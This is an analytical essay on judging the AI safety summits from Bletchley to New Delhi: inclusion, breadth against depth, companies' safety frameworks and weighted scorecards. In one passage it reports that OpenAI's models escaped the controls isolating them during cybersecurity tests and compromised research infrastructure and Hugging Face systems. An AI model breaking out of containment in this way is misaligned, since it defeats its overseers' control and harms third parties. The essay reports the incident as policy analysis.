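This makes the last step of the ladder hard to score. A month after the summit, *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that several of the initiatives were still at an early stage and that the declaration had no means of tracking them. The entry for benefits should therefore stay blank until someone can name a country that has received computing time, data or training because of the New Delhi summit. The investment pledges don't fill this gap, since most of that money was for India itself.

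An assessor also has to decide what counts as a benefit. American officials in New Delhi offered partner countries American chips, cloud services and models under local control, and called this AI sovereignty. A ministry that gets a good model this way is better off. But Hickok and colleagues warn that developing countries could end up renting the products of big technology companies. The UN's scientific panel similarly attributes the AI divide to unequal power over how AI develops as well as unequal access. It would be sensible to count the countries that can use a model separately from those that have the people and machines to adapt or replace it.

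Inclusion also changes a summit's agenda. In the more than 1,500 written submissions that preceded the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A summit that gives more governments influence will therefore probably spend less time on severe risks. Returning the agenda to safety is likely to conflict somewhat with giving the Global South more influence.

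### Access for civil society

A government doesn't speak for everyone in its country, so many critics judge inclusion by the treatment of civil society. The official list for Seoul has nine academic and civil society organisations and twice as many companies and industry bodies. None of the nine is based in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Paris had a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, but their influence varied and the main summit restricted access.

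New Delhi was more open. The organisers accredited civil society sessions as part of the main programme, and one side event on AI governance drew over 400 people. But the organisers barred civil society groups on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke, when heads of state and senior executives attended. Hickok and colleagues describe a "participation paradox" in which hosts increasingly invite these groups to speak but still exclude them from setting the agenda and making decisions. They helped organise the side event and work for organisations that want a bigger role, so their dissatisfaction is unsurprising. But their factual claims are specific, and Alanoca and Okolo also complained about the exclusion that day.

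Alanoca and Okolo point out that visas and the cost of Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, could keep the people who most need to be heard out of the summit there. According to BAKOM, the Swiss plan to hold consultations open to civil society in the months before the summit. These could help if the organisers use the results.

Comparing civil society groups' requests with the host's first draft and the final text would show whether the groups influenced the outcome. If they publish 20 requests before the summit and six appear in the final text, but four of those six were already in the first draft, the groups can claim credit for at most two. The test needs a public draft, so a host's refusal to publish one would be a bad sign.

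### Breadth against depth

If a summit's hosts need all the important parties to agree, and those parties judge a measure only on its own merits, the result can go no further than the least enthusiastic of them will accept. Arild Underdal, who helped develop the Oslo-Potsdam formula, called this the "law of the least ambitious programme" in work on fisheries agreements around 1980.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom, 1998) uses a formal model in which all members of an agreement follow the same policy, but states differ in how much cooperation they want. An agreement that starts with the states that want the most cooperation and admits the others later tends to end up deeper than one that admits everyone at the start, partly because latecomers join on terms the founders have already set. The European Union grew in roughly this way. On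 this model, a summit host would do better to start with a small group and expand it slowly.

Michael Gilligan argued in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the trade-off between broad membership and deep commitments comes from the assumption that every member must follow the same policy. If members can take on different duties, a reluctant state can join with a light duty and nobody else has to do less. The Montreal Protocol, for example, gave developing countries an extra ten years to phase out the main ozone-damaging chemicals.

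Suppose five governments are negotiating how many days before release a developer must give official testers access to a new model. The most that each would accept is 60, 50, 40, 20 and 5 days. Half of all frontier models come from the country whose government would accept only 5 days, and an eighth come from each of the other four.

| Arrangement | Governments taking part | Notice required | Average notice per model |
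|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all five | 5 | 5 days | 5 days |
| One rule for the keenest three | 3 | 40 days | 15 days |
| Different duties | 5 | 5 to 60 days | About 24 days |

The small group does better than the single weak rule, but it leaves five-eighths of the models with no required notice. Different duties produce the best average, although half of the models still get only five days' notice.

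Gilligan's solution, which lets countries take on different duties, makes a deep agreement possible but has two limits. Some agreements need a common rule, such as a shared format for test results. And governments that choose their own duties can choose what they already do, so somebody still has to press each country for more than it first offers. Promises that governments wrote for themselves worked well at the Nuclear Security Summits but much less well in the latest round of climate pledges.

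As Underdal words it, his law applies only when the parties consider a measure on its own merits, so they might also avoid it by trading concessions. Countries with large data centres could offer poorer ones computing time in return for support on testing rules, as in the G7's 2002 deal on debt relief and nuclear clean-up.

### What four summits can show

The table compares the broadest text from each summit, applying the UN panel's 2026 figures on computing power to all four.

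| Summit | Signatories | Computing power in signatory countries | Most demanding content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 29 | 90–100% | Shared recognition of catastrophic risk and plans for joint research |
| Seoul | 28 | 75–85% | A plan to identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris | 60 | 15–25% | Support for a network to study AI's effect on jobs |
| New Delhi | 92 | 90–100% | Taking note of voluntary frameworks |

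The broader texts are the shallower ones, but this is weak evidence of a connection between breadth and depth. If the two were unrelated, and Bletchley and Seoul count as equally broad, the four summits would still fall into this order by chance one time in twelve. The evidence is even weaker if an assessor doubts that the Paris text is deeper than New Delhi's. The summits also grew over time, so anything else that changed after Seoul, such as the host's priorities or the American administration, could explain the pattern equally well.

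The details of the negotiations are more informative than the numbers. According to DGA Group, the proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the Trusted AI Commons in the New Delhi declaration. The declaration also omits the word "inclusivity", which Washington had reportedly objected to in Paris. Together, these changes suggest that negotiators adjusted the text until the United States could sign, though this is an inference and other governments may have wanted the same changes. If so, the declaration became less ambitious in order to win over one powerful country, and the dozens of smaller signatories had little to do with it. Underdal's law would predict this, because it concerns the least willing party rather than the number of parties.

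The Paris summit fits the law badly, because its text was vague even though the United States did not sign it. Seoul fits better, because ministers there agreed on a more specific plan without China than governments at Bletchley had agreed on with China. However, this doesn't show whether China would have blocked the Seoul plan.

The companies' pledges at Seoul are the best counterexample, because they combined the summit series' most demanding promises with signatories from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East. Velasco and colleagues called them the first genuinely global agreement among advanced AI companies. But several signatories did not publish the frameworks they had promised, so participation was narrower in practice than the list of signatories suggests.

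### The two-track proposal

Velasco and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by proposing two tracks, a core group on advanced AI and a wider one on the public interest. Countries would qualify for the core group through criteria such as AI capabilities, expert talent, regulation, and authority over leading developers, with periodic reviews. The leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. Any political declaration would come mainly from the core group.

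The proposal names 16 possible members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. Together they would cover at least 90% of the computing power in the UN panel's figures. None is in Africa or Latin America.

This does better on the gap than Bletchley and Seoul, where a small leaders' session met without China. It does worse on legitimacy. The paper argues that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI issues. But a dangerous model could harm people in Lagos as easily as in London, and Nigeria would have no vote on the rules for it. The core group would also help decide who may join the wider group, so the excluded countries would not fully control even their own track.

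The plan may not produce a much deeper agreement either. If the 16 have to agree unanimously, the least enthusiastic of them still limits what they can agree to, and the United States and China would both be among them. Cutting participants from 92 to 16 helps only if the reluctant ones are among the 76 who leave.

A single text with different duties for different countries would suit Geneva better. Countries with frontier developers could promise to test models before release, rich countries could promise a stated amount of computing time, and countries that receive it could promise to report publicly on how they used it. Every government would have a say in the whole text, and an assessor could score each duty separately. The United States might still refuse the testing duty, but a list of which countries had accepted which duties would show that gap, unlike a declaration with 92 identical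 signatures.

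## Judging effects on AI developers

A small number of companies build, test and release the models that pose the risks governments discussed at Bletchley. A summit could meet every other criterion without making any of those models safer, so many people treat a change in developers' behaviour as the decisive test.

A summit's effect on AI developers is the hardest test to apply. Most of the relevant behaviour happens inside companies that have commercial reasons to keep it private. Only 20 organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which is too few for most statistical methods. Between 2024 and 2026, some of these companies also faced new laws and serious incidents with their own models, either of which could have changed their behaviour without a summit.

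### From a published policy to a changed decision

Suppose a company promises to give outside testers 30 days with every new model before release. The table ranks evidence that a summit changed the company's behaviour, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes a policy | The 30-day promise appears on its website | The policy may be too vague to matter |
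| The policy has content | It names the testers, the tests and the results that would stop a release | The company may ignore it |
| The company follows the policy when that is costly | A rival releases first, and the company still waits the full 30 days | It might have waited anyway |
| It would not have done so otherwise | Similar companies that made no such promise released after ten days | Those companies may differ in other ways |

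What a company gives up to keep a promise matters because it can keep many promises without giving up anything. If its model needs another six weeks of work anyway, giving testers 30 days doesn't show what the company prioritizes.

Twelve of the 20 signatories have published a safety framework, but fewer have done everything they promised. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), cites a civil society tracker that assessed the 16 original signatories after the February 2025 deadline. By its assessment, six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

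### What the frameworks contain

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the company states the most harm it is willing to risk, perhaps as a number of deaths. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0% to 100%, and two others checked them for consistency.

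The scores were low. Cohere got 8%, Anthropic got 34%, and the median was 18%.

| Area | Median | Best company | All the best provisions combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

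The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision among the twelve companies for each criterion. The overall score in that column is three times the median, so most companies could do much better by adopting provisions that others already have.

The criteria describe industries with decades of practice and require much more than the Seoul text, so a score of 18% does not mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul promises. But some of the weakest results are on things the companies did promise, such as risk thresholds. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development.

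Stelling and colleagues graded frameworks on whether they contain particular measures, not on whether those measures would work. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third with a score of 24%.

Any such grade applies to only one version of a framework, and companies revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, so those 230 were a little under half of all the changes.

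Companies' own explanations are a poor guide to these changes. In the eight revisions that came with an explanation, the companies left out 30% of the material changes and described another 34% too vaguely for a reader to know what had changed. For example, Google DeepMind had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research and gave doubling the pace as an example. In September 2025 it removed that figure and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

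Zhu's exact percentages are uncertain because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study. But Zhu released the passages behind every judgement, so a sceptic can check each one. An assessor should do the same kind of comparison on the full texts.

### Three companies under pressure

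In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, along with a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in some circumstances. It now promises to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic said publicly that it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", and it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels. This openness counts in its favour. But because Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before the promise became hard to keep, nobody will find out whether the company would have kept it.

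xAI was less open. According to Stelling and colleagues, it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally reports test results, although its framework had promised to share such results. Grok 4's hacking abilities also exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version came out the next month without those thresholds. A company can fairly change a draft, but the timing looks bad, and Zhu found no public explanation from xAI for this or any other revision of its framework.

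OpenAI is the best example of costly restraint. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

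OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It said that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary.

Stopping work on a model that a company cannot contain is close to what the Seoul signatories promised. But OpenAI paused only after its controls had failed, and it was rewriting its safety framework at the same time. The pause is good evidence that the company will sometimes accept a setback for safety, but much weaker evidence that it was following a policy it had committed to.

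### The White House commitments

Three cases are too few to show how companies usually behave. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* covers more cases, though for an earlier set of promises. Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

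The average company satisfied 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best and Apple did worst. Some promises fared far better than others.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Test for all the risks listed in the commitments | 2 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Empower their trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect threats from insiders | 1 |
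| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Among the eight full commitments, companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the 16 scored zero and none of the other five scored more than two-thirds, so the average cannot exceed 21%. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the lower figure is possible.

Watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content scored highest, at 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

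Companies seem best at keeping promises that also help them sell products, such as promises to report a model's abilities. But the researchers scored a promise zero whenever they found no public evidence that it had been kept, so the low score for security probably reflects both real neglect and justified secrecy.

The study also provides little evidence of whether the commitments changed anything, because the researchers searched for actions from the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed. They recommended that companies report what they had done differently because of a commitment, which would make such assessments much easier.

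### Testing for Seoul's influence

The dates on which companies first published a framework, taken from Zhu, are the best evidence that the Seoul summit mattered.

| Period | Companies that first published a framework |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| From the summit to January 2025 | Naver (June 2024), Magic (July 2024) |
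| 3–17 February 2025 | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Nvidia |

Nine companies published frameworks after the Seoul summit, seven of them within a 15-day period around the deadline at the Paris summit. If the nine had picked dates at random between the Seoul summit and 17 February, the expected number in those 15 days would be about 0.5. No law yet required a framework, so the deadline is by far the most likely explanation for the clustering.

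The summit deserves less credit for frameworks that companies published before signing the commitments. Magic published its framework seven months before it signed, so signing cannot have been the reason. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit opened, perhaps with the summit in mind, but before anyone had announced the commitments. The commitments also drew on the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as Ritchie and colleagues point out, so those three companies largely influenced the summit rather than the reverse.

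Comparing signatories with non-signatories is harder, because most leading developers outside China signed. The White House list provides a rough comparison group. Ten of its 16 companies also signed at Seoul or joined later. Three of those ten already had a framework, and five of the other seven later published one. None of the six companies that made only the White House commitments (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI) is on Zhu's list of companies that have published a framework.

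Much of the gap between five out of seven and none out of six is probably a selection effect, because few of those six companies compete to build the most capable models. The ten companies on both lists also had a better record on the White House commitments, averaging about 63%, while the other six averaged just over a third.

In China, signing made no visible difference to whether companies published frameworks. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by December 2025, and neither had Alibaba or DeepSeek, which did not sign. According to Zhang and colleagues, Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 Chinese companies that signed a domestic set of safety commitments in December 2024. These included testing models before release, so even a difference in conduct between the two groups would be hard to interpret.

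Company documents occasionally mention a summit. OpenAI (2023) published an update on severe risks for the Bletchley summit and described developing its first framework. This is direct evidence that the summit influenced what OpenAI announced and when. However, OpenAI also presented the work in that document as progress on the White House commitments, so the summit can't be given all the credit.

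A mention of the Seoul summit in a company's framework would show only that the company knew about its promise. Records showing that the company added a particular test or threshold because of the summit would be much more convincing evidence that the summit had an effect, especially if an earlier draft of the framework lacked that addition.

### Did the summits strengthen safety teams?

People who work at AI companies could say what changed after a summit, but few have done so publicly. The closest thing to insider testimony is a January 2025 statement by Velasco and colleagues that the summits had "empowered internal safety teams at AI companies".

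This is plausible, because a safety team that wants money for testing has a stronger case if the chief executive has promised a foreign government to publish a framework by February. Velasco and colleagues were also well placed to know, since two of them worked at Google DeepMind and organisers of earlier summits attended their workshop.

But the organisers gave no example, number or source for the claim, and they had an interest in the reputation of the summit series. They also wrote before the February deadline, when most of the frameworks that the Seoul summit may have prompted did not yet exist.

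The available measurements offer little support. In the White House study, only Google and Inflection AI had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that they empowered their trust and safety teams. These teams mostly handle product misuse, so this is an imperfect measure of whether companies empower the teams that study catastrophic risks. Inflection never published a safety framework, which suggests that a company can empower its trust and safety team without publishing one.

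Stelling and colleagues looked more directly at who has power over risky decisions. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for having an executive risk officer, and seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge management. OpenAI has a safety advisory group, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it. A safety team could still have gained influence informally, which a framework would not necessarily show.

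Interviews could settle much of the question of whether the Seoul summit changed how companies handle safety. An assessor could ask safety staff at several companies what budget, headcount and power to delay a release they had in April 2024, the month before the summit, and again a year later. If a team grew from 20 people to 40 while the whole company also doubled in size, the growth would be weak evidence that the summit had an effect. The evidence would be much stronger if the team gained a veto over releases in the month after the summit and its members could identify the meeting where executives agreed to it. Former employees may be freer to answer, though some will have left because they were unhappy, which could bias their answers.

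### Laws, customers and incidents

Since 2025, law has become a strong alternative explanation for what companies publish. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) released a second framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic had published a similar compliance document in December 2025, two weeks before California's law took effect. Counting these documents as late results of the Seoul summit would credit the summit for the effects of legislation, except to the extent that it had shaped the laws.

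Companies still do some things that no law requires. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the company's older voluntary framework in place for practices that go beyond its legal duties. But a legal minimum can lead a company to weaken a voluntary standard. Microsoft used to promise to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning the schedule with "regulatory obligations".

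AI developers continued to weaken their commitments after California's law took effect in January 2026. In Zhu's sample, 78% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them before the law took effect, and 72% did afterwards. The difference is too small, and the sample too mixed, to show that the law had any effect on these changes.

Customers may also influence developers. A bank that buys access to a model has reason to ask how the developer protects it, and might refuse to buy without a good answer. But there is little evidence that customers caused any particular change. An assessor could look for safety requirements in large contracts and check whether companies that sell mainly to businesses adopted a measure before those that sell mainly to the public.

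Incidents are the best-documented cause of recent changes in developers' conduct. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes rules the company adopted after its models got out of their test environments. Its most advanced training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. In September, Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

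These rules affect how OpenAI trains and uses its models, so they matter more than another published document would. They came more than two years after the Seoul summit and within months of the Hugging Face breach. The summit might have helped OpenAI respond faster, because the company already had a framework and people responsible for it. But the framework dates from before Seoul, so most of the credit for a faster response would belong to the company, the White House and perhaps the Bletchley summit.

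### How much to credit to Seoul

Three of the twelve frameworks published by February 2025 existed before the Seoul summit, and the earlier trend would have added about three more by the Paris summit that month. It is therefore reasonable to credit Seoul with roughly six to nine of the twelve.

That share has fallen since then. California's law would have required the larger developers to publish a framework by January 2026 even if they had signed nothing. If the law would have passed without Seoul, the summit's effect on those companies was to bring publication forward by about eleven months. The earlier publication was still useful because outsiders could study and criticise the frameworks before legislators had finished writing the rules.

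The summit probably did less for the quality of the frameworks. In Stelling and colleagues' grades, the three companies that published before Seoul average 29%, and the nine that published afterwards average 16%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the later group, since the first three include some of the leading developers and had already revised their frameworks. Even so, the deadline seems to have produced many thin documents. No one can put a percentage on Seoul's contribution to their content from the available evidence.

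Assessors cannot currently credit the Seoul summit with any action that delayed an AI company's work or cost it money. OpenAI's pauses followed failures of its own controls, while Anthropic and xAI weakened or removed promises. The summit may still have had an effect, because a company that quietly delayed a dangerous model might never say so. To claim more for Seoul, its supporters would need to find at least one such action that a company would not have taken without its promise there.

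## Reaching a verdict when the yardsticks disagree

The Seoul summit did more than the other three to change what AI companies publish, but China signed neither of its texts. The New Delhi summit has the most signatories but has so far produced the least. Anyone who still wants one verdict per summit can combine the yardsticks by asking an expert for a single grade, adding up weighted scores, or setting minimum conditions that strengths elsewhere cannot offset.

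### One grade for a whole summit

Nicholas Bayne gave each G7 summit from 1975 to 2002 a single letter grade. The highest was an A for Bonn in 1978, where the leaders agreed a deal that combined economic stimulus, energy policy and freer trade. Bayne (2003), in *G8 Performance from Birmingham to Evian and Beyond*, calls this deal the classic example of a bargain across several subjects, which he ranks as the highest form of summit cooperation. The lowest grade was an E for Bonn in 1985, where the leaders could not agree on a starting date for new trade talks.

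Readers can easily accept that the first summit was better than the second, but they will find it much harder to check how good either was. Kirton's *Summit Achievement Grades, by Cycle, 1975-2002* (2003) grades summits on the overall importance of their agreements, including both coordinated policies and new institutions. It doesn't mark the two separately, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the grade.

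The grades are also a poor guide to whether countries kept their commitments. *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance* (Kirton, 2026) lists compliance of 57% for Bonn 1978 and 64% for Bonn 1985, so the summit with the worst grade has the better compliance score. Those figures cover only three commitments for 1978 and two for 1985, which is far too few to rank the summits, but they do show that Bayne was grading something other than compliance.

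The A also doesn't settle whether the 1978 summit caused the cooperation. Heeney (1988), in *Canadian Foreign Policy and the Seven Power Summits*, thought policies had probably converged more than governments had coordinated them. The policies did not last long either. Bayne and Putnam explain in *The G-7 Summit Comes of Age* that a more austere strategy prevailed after the second oil shock.

Other graders have reached quite different results. Ella Kokotsis read everything Putnam and Bayne had published on the G7, ranked the summits as they had, and converted the ranking into letter grades, which appear in Kirton's *Explaining G8 Effectiveness in the Approach to the New Millenium*. In *The Diplomacy of Concert*, Kirton used the same method to grade summits from editorials in Canada's *Globe and Mail*.

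| Summit | Bayne | Kokotsis, from Putnam and Bayne's writings | *Globe and Mail* editorials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 1989 | B+ | A− | A |
| Houston 1990 | D | B+ | B+ |
| London 1991 | B− | B+ | C |
| Munich 1992 | D | B | B− |
| Tokyo 1993 | C+ | B+ | B |
| Naples 1994 | C | C | B− |

Kokotsis tried to reproduce Bayne's judgement, but her grade matched his for only one of six summits. Nobody can tell from the letter grades alone why Houston gets a D in one column and a B+ in the other two.

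A letter grade also cannot express conditions. Within a week of the 2001 Genoa summit, Bayne (2001) wrote in *Impressions of the Genoa Summit, 20-22 July 2001* that the summit would rank very high if governments carried out all its main promises, but doubted that they would. That verdict was more useful than the B+ that Kirton listed for Genoa two years later.

A single overall grade is quick to give, and an experienced judge can allow for things that no scoring rule covers. But a reader who disagrees with the grade has nothing specific to correct.

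### Evian, function by function

Kirton's assessment of the 2026 G7 summit in Evian came out six weeks after the summit ended. It gives evidence for each of his six functions, then an overall grade of A−, or "strong".

| Function | Evian | Earlier G7 summits |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic political management | All nine leaders came; the documents paid members 19 compliments | 4 compliments on average |
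| Deliberation | Nine documents with 9,161 words | Five documents with 10,842 words |
| Direction setting | 4 affirmations of democracy and human rights | 33 |
| Decision making | 172 commitments | 154 |
| Delivery | Not yet known | 78% average compliance |
| Development of global governance | Three new groups of officials | About two |

This is much easier to argue with. A reader might object that compliments are an odd measure of support at home, or that all 172 commitments could be shallow. The comparison on direction setting is harsher than it looks, because a few summits with very high counts raise the average. Seventeen of the 51 earlier summits had fewer than four affirmations, and Bonn 1978, the only summit Bayne graded A, had none.

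Kirton does not explain how he gets an A− from the six functions when one of them, delivery, has no grade yet. He also writes that inaction on climate change prevented a "very strong" performance, although climate is not one of the functions. Someone who cares about AI might have given a lower grade, because the leaders met the heads of AI companies but made no commitments on AI beyond ten on protecting minors online.

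Kirton had come closer to an explicit method with the 2008 summit in Japan. In *2008 Summit Grades*, he scored ten items, from 62% for the world economy and energy to 85% for climate change, and gave the summit 78% overall. He disclosed that he had given extra weight to the host's priorities and the group's democratic mission, but not how much. Because he published the individual scores, readers can calculate that their plain average is about 77%, so the weighting can't have mattered greatly.

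### How weights and minimum conditions work

To calculate a weighted score, the assessor gives each yardstick a numerical weight for its importance, scores the summit on each one, multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results. British civil servants use a careful version of this method to compare policy options, and two of their guides are helpful here, although judging a past summit is a different task.

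A criterion's weight should reflect both its importance and how much the options differ on it. The usual mistake is to consider only importance. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024) gives the example of a family choosing a car. Safety matters a great deal to them, but it should have little weight if all the cars on their list are about equally safe. The guide recommends "swing weighting", in which people compare how much the gap between the best and worst options matters on each criterion. For AI summits, they would ask whether the gap between the best and worst summits on developers' behaviour matters more than the gap on inclusion.

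The guide also recommends changing the weights to see whether the ranking changes. In its example, option A beats option C by 85 points to 78.5. When the weight on one criterion rises from 50% to 60%, C wins by 83 to 82.5. But C's score on another criterion had changed from 40 to 80 between two of the guide's tables, apparently by mistake. With the original 40, A would have won under both sets of weights. Readers can catch such an error only if the assessor publishes every score.

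In a weighted total, a strength on one criterion can make up for a weakness on another. That is often reasonable, but some failures should not be offset, just as a learner driver who runs a red light should fail the test however well they park. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) suggests setting an absolute minimum for each criterion and removing the options that miss it before adding up the scores.

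### A worked scorecard

In the table below, 0 means a summit has nothing to show so far, 1 a little, 2 a fair amount and 3 a lot. The scores are illustrative, and several could reasonably be a point higher or lower.

| Yardstick | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledges kept | 2: the promised scientific report appeared | 2: 12 of 20 companies published frameworks | 0: few checkable promises, and no evidence that anyone kept them | 0: no scorable commitments in the declaration |
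| Institutions that last | 2: the report has reached a second edition but relies on Britain | 2: the institutes' network survived a change of US government but works slowly | 1: Current AI has money, but its results are unclear | 0: too early to credit any initiative with results |
| Norms spread | 1: it sped up the first company policies | 2: the framework norm reached the EU's Code | 0: no new standard has spread from its statement | 0: too early to find one |
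| Inclusion | 2: the US and China signed, but China had a limited role | 1: China signed neither text | 2: China signed and India co-chaired, but the US refused | 3: 92 signatories, including the US and China |
| Developers' behaviour | 1: seven developers published policies just before it | 2: six to nine frameworks probably came out because of it | 0: companies published then to meet Seoul's deadline | 0: the companies have until Geneva to keep their promises |

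New Delhi's zeros are partly due to timing, since Bletchley has had three years to produce results and New Delhi less than ten months. New Delhi gets a 0 for pledges because its compliance rate is undefined and the total requires a score for every criterion. Leaving out the criteria where it is too early to judge would be worse, because New Delhi would keep only its 3 for inclusion, which would give it a perfect average.

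The next step is to choose weights. Both sets below add up to 10, so the highest possible total is 30.

| Yardstick | Weights favouring risk reduction | Weights favouring inclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Pledges kept | 2 | 1 |
| Institutions that last | 2 | 2 |
| Norms spread | 2 | 1 |
| Inclusion | 1 | 5 |
| Developers' behaviour | 3 | 1 |

Under the risk weights, for example, Bletchley gets (2 × 2) + (2 × 2) + (1 × 2) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 3) = 15.

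| Summit | Total with risk weights | Total with inclusion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 15 (second) | 18 (first) |
| Seoul | 19 (first) | 15 (joint second) |
| Paris | 4 (third) | 12 (fourth) |
| New Delhi | 3 (fourth) | 15 (joint second) |

The order changes a lot when inclusion gets half of all the weight. New Delhi rises from last to joint second, but Bletchley comes first because it did fairly well on inclusion and also achieved results on other criteria.

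No set of weights could put Paris ahead of Bletchley, because Bletchley scores at least as well on every yardstick and better on four.

The totals are good only for ranking the summits. Seoul's 19 against Paris's 4 does not mean that Seoul was nearly five times as successful. The Government Analysis Function warns against reading totals as ratios, because the zero point on such scales is arbitrary.

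Seoul's first place under the risk weights is fairly safe. It leads by 4, and a one-point change in any score can move a total by at most 3. Bletchley's first place under the inclusion weights is much less safe, because one point on inclusion is worth 5. If Seoul scored 2 for inclusion instead of 1, its total would rise to 20 and it would come first under both sets of weights. An assessor could defend that 2, since the company pledges had signatories from several regions. If Bletchley's inclusion score fell to 1, Seoul and New Delhi would share first place. No other one-point change would alter who comes first.

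### Adding a minimum condition

If a summit must score at least 1 on developers' behaviour to count as a success, Paris and New Delhi are ruled out. Seoul still ranks first under the risk weights and Bletchley under the inclusion weights.

The verdict now depends on Bletchley's score of 1 for developers' behaviour, which is based mostly on the timing of seven company policies. If a sceptic changed that score to 0, only Seoul would qualify, so it would win whatever the weights.

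Someone who cares more about inclusion could set a different minimum, such as a 2 on that yardstick, and exclude Seoul instead.

| Minimum condition | First with risk weights | First with inclusion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seoul | Bletchley |
| At least 1 on developers' behaviour | Seoul | Bletchley |
| At least 2 on inclusion | Bletchley | Bletchley |
| Both | Bletchley | Bletchley |

A minimum condition can decide the verdict as easily as a set of weights can, and it needs just as much justification. The best minimums describe something without which the summit would have failed at its main purpose. Like the other criteria, they should be written down before the summit opens.

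### One achievement under several yardsticks

Seoul gets 2 for pledges kept and 2 for developers' behaviour, largely because companies published the same safety frameworks. These two yardsticks account for half of the risk weights, so one achievement counts for far more than anyone intended. Some of Bletchley's achievements are also counted twice. Its scientific report earns points for both pledges and institutions, and the seven company policies for both norms and developers' behaviour.

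ACT Treasury, the finance ministry of Australia's capital territory, warns that double counting happens when criteria overlap. One sign of overlap is that people can't score one criterion without first asking about another.

If the frameworks are counted only under developers' behaviour, Seoul's score for pledges falls to 0. Seoul can keep its 2 for norms, because the EU's adoption of the norm is a separate effect with its own evidence. If Bletchley's report is counted only under institutions, and the seven policies only under developers' behaviour, Bletchley's scores for pledges and norms both fall to 0.

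| Summit | Risk weights, each achievement counted once | Inclusion weights, each achievement counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 9 | 15 |
| Seoul | 15 | 13 |
| Paris | 4 | 12 |
| New Delhi | 3 | 15 |

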